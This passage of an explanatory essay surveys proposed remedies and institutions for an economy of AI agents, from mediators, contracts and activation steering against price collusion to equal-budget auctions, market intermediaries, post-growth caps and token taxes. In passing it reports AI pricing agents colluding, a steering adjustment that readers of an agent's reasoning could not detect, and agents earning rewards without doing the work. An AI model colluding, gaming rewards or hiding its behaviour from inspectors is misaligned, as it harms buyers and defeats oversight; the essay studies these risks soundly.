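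Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples are theoretical, but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of mediator on six language models in *CoopEval*. In their prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent can let a mediator play for it, and both know that the mediator cooperates if both use it and betrays otherwise. If the other agent uses the mediator, an agent gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If the other agent doesn't, an agent still does at least as well by using the mediator as by playing for itself.

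The researchers measured how far each arrangement moved agents from universal betrayal (0) to universal cooperation (1), averaged over four games:

| Arrangement | Score | Score after users switch to the best-earning models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23–0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Binding contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

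The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them, so they didn't need a human expert to write the terms. The last column shows a simulation in which users gradually abandon models that earn less. This eliminates the more cooperative models when there is no arrangement, but cooperation spreads under a mediator or contracts because cooperating then earns more.

These tools help the players, but buyers are not players in the pricing game. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains about 7 for one round, so a contract that made it pay its rival 8 would sustain a cartel by making undercutting unprofitable. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could also count affected outsiders as players. A platform that earns a commission on every sale might have little reason to include them.

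### Changing the agents themselves

Another approach is to reward agents for more than their own payoff. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with several kinds of reward. One was the two players' combined payoff. With the payoffs above, cooperating then earns 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other player betrays. The training could undo selfish behaviour that the model had learned earlier, and some of the new behaviour carried over to other simple games.

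*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary training for an agent's own reward makes language models more exploitative in such games. A method that takes into account how an agent's choices will affect what its partner learns made agents more cooperative without making them easy to exploit.

The difficulty is getting firms to use such agents. Tewolde and colleagues note that this remedy depends on well-meaning users or developers. In their tests without any special arrangement, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most games, and it was also the model that the simulated users abandoned.

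Riemer and colleagues changed an agent's behaviour without retraining it. They found the moments in earlier games that led to the largest shifts in behaviour, 50 towards collusion and 50 towards competition. They then compared the model's internal activity in the two groups and shifted that activity towards the competitive pattern while the model reasoned. The average price fell from 1.67 to 1.49, almost exactly the competitive level. Shifting the activity towards the collusive pattern raised the price to 1.77. Seven language models that read the agents' written reasoning could not tell these settings apart. A firm could therefore reverse the adjustment, and an inspector who read the agent's reasoning would probably miss it.

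### Taxes designed by a learning program

The oldest of these projects, the AI Economist, looked at the distribution of income. Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced it in 2020 as a program that learns to set taxes. In its simulated world, workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn to earn the most money with the least effort, while the planner learns which taxes give the best result.

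The planner's main goal was to maximize productivity multiplied by equality. If total income is 100 and equality is 0.6 out of 1, the score is 60. A tax that lowers income to 90 but raises equality to 0.75 scores 67.5, so the planner would prefer it. The researchers reported that the planner's taxes scored 16% higher than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. In games with human players, an AI-designed tax did about as well as Saez's formula on the same measure.

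A fuller version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2022. That year, researchers at DeepMind trained a program to share out the proceeds of an investment game in a way human players would vote for, and a majority preferred its scheme to the alternatives. *LLM Economist* (Karten and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for both the planner and the workers, with profiles based on US census data. These programs optimise whatever goal their designers choose, so people still have to decide how much weight to give equality.

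### Who would run each remedy

| Remedy | Pattern it addresses | Who must run it | How agents or their owners might adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Collusion | Each firm | Leave the instruction out |
| Damages penalty | Collusion | A regulator that can estimate the competitive price | Keep prices where the penalty is still small |
| New competitor | Collusion | Someone willing to fund it | Start a price war until it leaves |
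| Rulebook with fines | Collusion | A regulator or platform that sees every firm's output | Stay just below the thresholds |
| Mediators and contracts | Races | A third party that everyone trusts | Use them to run a cartel |
| Training to consider others | Races | Developers | Owners switch to tougher agents |
| Learned taxes | Inequality, one part of exclusion | A government | Shift income between periods |

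The first remedy is the easiest to try and to evade, because the firm that profits from high prices writes the instructions. The others need a body that has authority over several firms, or at least their trust. Most of the trials assume that this body exists, is honest and has good data. The trials are also small. Those on pricing used two or three sellers, a few hundred rounds and customers who follow a formula. No regulator in the pricing trials faced lobbying or a lawsuit.

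Lower prices also do little to help people the economy no longer needs. In Garra's experiment, the penalty cut the price by about 13% under the first wording, but someone with no income still couldn't afford the product. More competition could even speed up exclusion. In the Layoff Trap example, adding a third firm to an industry of two raises automation from 52.5% of tasks to 58%. None of these trials tested the automation tax meant to correct this.

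## Proposed institutions for an economy of agents

The trials in the last section each tested remedies in one small market, and most of those remedies wouldn't provide an income to people whose work nobody needs. Some researchers and legislators propose larger changes, such as new kinds of market for agents, a different goal for the economy, or new ways to share the income from AI. Nobody has tried these designs at scale with AI agents, so the case for them rests on argument, small pilots and a few similar older schemes.

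### A separate market for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where AI agents trade with each other. It distinguishes markets that somebody designs from markets that arise by accident, and calls a market permeable if events inside it easily affect the economy outside. The researchers expect that, without a deliberate effort, agents will start trading in the existing economy and create a huge, highly permeable market that nobody designed.

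Agents in a more isolated market might have their own currency, with limits on how quickly anyone could exchange it for money. If trading programs caused a crash like the one in May 2010, prices would collapse inside the agent market, but pension funds outside it would lose much less. Automated overseers would watch the trades, freeze suspicious ones and pass only the hardest cases to people. The isolation could never be complete, because agents eventually have to buy real goods and services for their owners, such as hotel rooms.

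Isolation would mainly limit the damage from fast races. But no company can create it alone, and each firm gains by letting its agents pay with money that every shop accepts. Firms therefore have the same kind of reason to connect their agents as the ten delivery firms had to send out their trucks. Financial regulators would have the most reason to maintain the barrier, since they would have to deal with a crash that spread. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with supervised pilots, for example on a university's energy grid. A separate currency would do little for workers, however, because a firm that replaces its drivers saves their wages whatever currency its agents use.

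### Auctions with equal budgets

The designers of an agent market could also decide how much currency each user starts with. Suppose two people's agents compete for a specialist's last appointment this week. If the agents bid ordinary money, the richer user's agent bids $500 and the poorer user's bids $50, so the richer user gets the appointment even if the poorer one is in much more pain.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each agent then divides its budget among the things its owner wants. With 100 tokens each, the bids might look like this:

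| | Poorer user's bid | Richer user's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist appointment | 80 | 20 | Poorer user |
| Fast computing time | 15 | 45 | Richer user |
| Holiday cottage | 5 | 35 | Richer user |

If winners pay what they bid, each user spends 80 tokens and has 20 left. Dworkin considered such a result fair if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover currency. Suppose each user bids what an item is worth to them. The poorer user then values their own result at 100 tokens and the richer user's at only 40. The richer user likewise values their own result at 100 and the poorer user's at 40, so neither envies the other.

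The auction addresses exclusion only for the goods in it, and somebody has to supply those goods. A private clinic would rather have the $500, because it can't pay its nurses in tokens. Public hospitals, universities and charities are more likely to host such auctions, since they often give things out without charging a market price. Since 2005, Feeding America, a network of food banks, has let its members bid for donated truckloads of food with a special currency. Food banks that serve more poor people get more of the currency. The Wharton business school uses artificial money to allocate places on its courses. These schemes show that such markets can last, though people, not AI agents, decide what to ask for in them.

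Agents with equal budgets can still differ in how well they bid. An agent that predicted the richer user's bid of 20 could win the appointment with 21 tokens instead of 80 and spend the other 59 on something else. In Anthropic's office market, stronger agents got better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't seem to notice. The operator could give everyone the same bidding program, but its copies may make the same mistakes. Unrelated mistakes would roughly cancel out in a large market, but Hadfield and Koh point out that prices stop reflecting what people want if agents misjudge their owners in the same direction.

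People who have no agent, or don't want one, would get nothing from the auction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and think other mechanisms would have to provide for them.

### If people can sell their tokens

Now suppose the richer user offers the poorer one $200 for 70 tokens. The offer is tempting because the poorer user could spare only $50 for the appointment after rent and food. After the sale, the richer user has 170 tokens and can bid 90 for the appointment, 45 for the computing time and 35 for the cottage. The poorer user has 30 tokens and wins nothing, so money has again decided who sees the specialist.

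The poorer user chose the $200, though, and may be better off with it. Tokens that people can sell work much like an equal cash payment to everyone. Resale helps if the auction is meant to raise poor people's incomes, but defeats the purpose if the auction is meant to allocate doctor's appointments by medical need.

Tomašev and colleagues want controls on exchanging agent currency for money. They cite research on local currencies that recommends banning such exchange, or at least setting a low limit on it. A ban would also have to stop the winner from selling the appointment itself. The operator would have to prevent one person from registering as ten people and collecting 1,000 tokens. Some existing systems check that each account belongs to a different person, for instance by scanning irises, but people could still rent out their accounts.

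### Markets built around public goals

An auction with equal budgets does little about harm to bystanders. Residents near the ten delivery firms might all want quiet streets, but each could leave the bidding to the neighbours. For shared problems, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "mission economies", in which a public body sets a goal, such as saving water, and agents earn currency by contributing to it. This could counter a race by rewarding firms for benefits they would otherwise ignore.

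Each delivery firm gains 4 by sending its truck, so the town could keep all ten trucks in the garage either by charging 4.10 for each truck sent or by paying each firm 4.10 not to send one. The charge would cost the residents nothing, whereas the payments would cost them 41 in taxes to avoid 30 of harm. Each firm would collect 4.10 and also escape its loss of 5, and other firms might buy trucks just to collect money for not using them. Payments make more sense when the goal requires somebody to do something new, such as finding leaks in a water network.

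A government would have reason to keep paying as long as voters cared about the goal. But the mission approach has yet to produce results in many of the areas where people have proposed it. Tomašev and colleagues report several criticisms, including that officials tend to favour particular solutions and that progress on one goal can set back another. AI agents might also find ways to earn the reward without doing the work. The researchers respond that a mission should pay for outcomes without choosing an industry in advance, and that officials could adjust the payments quickly when something went wrong.

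### Richer descriptions of what people value

Officials and agents can pursue what people value only if they know what it is. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the information they usually rely on leaves most of this out. For example, someone may join a social network to feel close to friends, but the recommendation system measures time spent, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. None of these measures shows whether the person feels closer to friends or is scrolling compulsively.

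A record of choices shows what people picked but not why. Written principles can be too vague. An AI system told to "be helpful" still has to guess what that means when a student asks for the answers to an exam. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which also record the reasons behind a value and how it connects to other values. For example, a user who asks for help with healthy living might mostly want to enjoy being active. An assistant that knew this would give different advice from one that tried to improve the user's blood test results.

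Three of the same researchers had already tested one method. A language model interviewed people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion, but on reflection they cared about whether the girl could talk to trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and an algorithm combined these judgements to find the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

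The interview deliberately filters out slogans and anything people want only as a means to something else. A believer who thinks the Bible settles the matter might feel that the interviewer had replaced a firm conviction with a milder one. Edelman and colleagues say they restrict the form a value can take but not its content, but in this example the form seems to have affected the content. They describe the whole approach as still mostly theoretical. People who accept a procedure for choosing a chatbot's answers might also be less willing to accept it if their jobs or land were at stake.

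### Paying suppliers by results

A company that earns money from compulsive scrolling has little reason to want a better description of its users' values. Edelman and colleagues propose changing its incentives with AI agents that bargain for large groups of consumers. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, published in June 2025, explains the idea in more detail. A customer who pays $20 can't persuade a large company to rewrite its contract, but 100,000 such customers together pay the company $2 million. The intermediary asks its members what they hope to get, groups people with similar needs, and pays suppliers according to how well they deliver what those members wanted. Some airlines already have a similar arrangement for engine maintenance, which they pay for by the hour of flight.

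The institute uses car repair as an example. Suppose a careful repair costs the garage $350 and keeps 95% of cars running for six months, while a careless one costs $250 and keeps 60% running. If every repair earns $450, the garage makes $100 from careful work and $200 from careless work. If the intermediary instead pays $500 when the car is still running after six months and $100 when it isn't, the garage makes an average of $130 from careful work and $90 from careless work.

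The intermediary could measure the results by interviewing the drivers. But a careless garage could pay drivers $50 each to report that their failed cars were fine, and would then make $230 per repair. Each of these drivers has a broken car either way, and gains $50 by lying. The institute lists this kind of bribery among the main problems to solve. Data from the cars would make lying harder, but the garage could still favour newer cars that would probably have kept running anyway.

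Wellbeing is harder to measure than whether an engine is running. If a company earned more when users of its AI companion reported being happy, the companion could encourage them to give higher ratings. Results also depend on things a supplier can't control. A reader of the institute's post gave the example of a gym, whose members may not turn up or train properly.

The Meaning Alignment Institute wants intermediaries to be audited nonprofits that compete for members and use transparent methods. Members can then check the scoring, but suppliers can also see what to manipulate. The institute planned to test an intermediary in the summer of 2025 by arranging social events for 200 people. In August, it was seeking testers for a social app to use in this research.

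Intermediaries could reduce harmful competition for people's attention. They could also weaken collusion, because a seller that undercut its rivals might win 100,000 customers at once. Members would have reason to keep an intermediary going if it got them better results, and so would careful suppliers that now lose business to careless ones. But an intermediary bargains with its members' money, so it can't do much for people who have no money.

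### Meeting needs instead of maximising growth

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI will not serve people well in an economy whose main goal is growth. They are post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop treating higher output as an aim. They would replace maximising with satisficing, which here means meeting several needs at once without exceeding set limits. They suggest using Kate Raworth's Doughnut as a guide. The inner edge of this ring-shaped diagram marks minimum levels of things like health and education, and the outer edge marks environmental limits.

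Suppose the ten delivery agents had to deliver every parcel within two days and keep noise below a limit. If they could do this with their existing trucks, they would have no reason to send more. But a rival that still maximised profit might take their customers, so new instructions wouldn't be enough. O'Neill and colleagues would also cap energy and material use, and they suggest turning the leading AI companies into collectively owned nonprofits. They would like the agent economy to be smaller too, because they prefer AI tools that people control to agents that make decisions for people.

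A cap on firms' land use can protect people who own nothing. In the earlier example of a region with 100 units of land, limiting firms to 40 would leave 60 for people at the old price of 1, however rich the firms became. Giving people about 56% of all rents would divide the land the same way, but would also let someone who preferred a smaller home spend the money on something else.

The cap would prevent firms from producing whatever they would have made on the extra land. That might be computing that benefits nobody, or it might be cheap medicine. Growth has funded much of the improvement in people's health and comfort, and a list of needs drawn up in 1900 wouldn't have included antibiotics. O'Neill and colleagues respond that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs. The evidence for this is mixed. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers found in 2023 that most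 Americans' happiness kept rising with income well above $100,000 a year, though each extra dollar mattered less. A cap on energy would still allow growth from using energy more efficiently.

International competition may be a bigger obstacle. If one country capped its data centres, companies could build them elsewhere, and that country might fall behind militarily as well as economically. O'Neill and colleagues suggest developing AI through an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but the leading countries would have to give up an advantage to join. At home, people who pay for strained power grids would have reason to support caps, but governments that rely on growth to fund pensions would have reason to loosen them.

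### Taxing AI use

A tax on AI use can raise money for people who lose their incomes, and it wouldn't require a country to give up growth. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, which here means the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, not the auction currency. Many AI companies charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

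The company would owe this tax where the customer is, so Argentina could tax its residents' use of a model that runs in Texas. Moving the servers abroad would not reduce the bill. A powerful country might still threaten tariffs to protect its AI companies, as the United States did when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together could resist that pressure better than one country could alone.

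The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens. If their counts proved unreliable, the government could charge a standard amount for each type of model, or as a last resort send auditors to inspect the model itself. A company that ran a freely available model on its own computers would still be hard to tax, so Irwin and colleagues suggest research into tracking advanced chips.

A more basic limitation is that the token tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced its clerks with an AI company's agents would pay no token tax for using those agents. The tax would therefore do little to slow automation, unlike the Pigouvian tax in the Layoff Trap model. It would also leave most of the activity untaxed in an economy where agents mainly worked for businesses.

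American politicians have proposed other versions. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from charges on data centres' electricity to public ownership, and argues that taxes can also "check power". *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would fund jobs in areas such as house building and child care. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would also use taxes on technology companies to help with job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

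The House bill's starting rates wouldn't replace many wages. If AI companies earned $500 billion a year in the United States, 3% would be $15 billion, or about $55 for each adult. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year.

### Income and influence

A policy can protect people's living standards without preserving their influence over the economy. It then prevents absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment.

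| Policy | Living standards | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Helps everyone, including people who can't work | Recipients depend on the government to keep paying |
| Job guarantee | Helps people who can work | Workers have leverage only if somebody needs what they do |
| Public investment fund | Pays more when AI companies do well | Whoever votes the fund's shares gains influence |
| Personal shares that nobody can sell | Also pay more when AI companies do well | Each citizen has a small vote |

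The Meaning Alignment Institute shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people on a basic income would depend on whoever controlled the wealth from AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and its experience offers some evidence both for and against this worry. The governor halved the payment in 2016, but the programme has lasted, partly because almost every voter receives the money.

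O'Neill and colleagues would rather use the gains from AI to guarantee everyone a job, because they fear that a basic income alone would leave people without a purpose. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs easiest to automate, by 2013 estimates, were the least satisfying. By 2023 estimates, this pattern had weakened or even reversed, so AI may now take over work that people enjoy. A guaranteed job in child care could offer purpose as well as pay, but it would preserve less of the worker's influence if a machine could do the same work.

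Ownership gives people a claim on profits and can give them votes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, which they would pay in shares to a new public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). If a fund held $1 trillion of shares and paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $120 a year. That is modest, but the payment would grow if AI companies took over more of the economy, which is when people would need it most.

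A government that owned half of these companies would gain when they overcharged their customers, so it might be less eager to stop collusion. It would also have more power over its citizens, unless they controlled how the fund voted. Giving people their own shares avoids concentrating power this way but raises the same problem as the auction tokens. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many poor people soon sold theirs cheaply. A ban on selling would keep ownership broad, though people who urgently needed cash might resent it.

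Even equal ownership might not protect people. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is mainly about people's collective position, and only secondarily about inequality between them. Like Kulveit and colleagues, it warns that society will have less incentive to care about people once AI replaces their labour. Shares and votes protect people only if courts and officials enforce them, so they would offer less protection under a government that had automated those jobs too.

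### Whose goals count

These proposals disagree about whose goals should guide the economy. Suppose a town of 1,000 people owns 1,000 hours of computing time, and 600 residents want to use it for games while 400 want medical research. Each proposal would handle the disagreement differently:

| Proposal | Whose goals count | How it would settle the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-budget auction | Every user's, whatever they are | Equal bids would give about 600 hours to games and 400 to research |
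| Public-goal market | Those of whoever sets the mission | Officials or voters would choose, and agents would compete to deliver |
| Full-Stack Alignment | Those that people endorse on reflection | Residents would judge which values are wiser in this case |
| Market intermediary | Its members' | People with different aims could join different groups |
| Post-growth economy | Basic needs within environmental limits | Public deliberation would set priorities, probably with unmet health needs first |
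| Taxes and basic income | Voters', and then each recipient's | An election would set the payment, and people would buy what they liked |
| Shared ownership | The owners' | Owners or their representatives would vote |

The auction lets the minority direct some of the 1,000 hours, whereas a simple vote could give all of them to games. But medical research may benefit everyone, including people who didn't bid for it, so some residents who value research might spend their tokens on games and hope that others will bid for research. A public-goal market could correct this, though its officials might choose a project that few residents want.

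Reflection and public debate could change people's minds, which an auction doesn't try to do. The 600 might discover that they mainly want to spend time with friends, which doesn't need as much computing. But the interviewer, or the most persuasive speakers at a public meeting, might also keep steering them towards research. A person who still wanted to play games would do better in the auction, or with a basic income to spend freely.

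All of these methods also depend on who may take part. An American fund would pay Americans, even if the companies it owned put call-centre workers in the Philippines out of work. A token tax would let the Philippines raise money from its own residents' use of AI, but the tax would raise little if they used little AI, however many jobs the country had lost.
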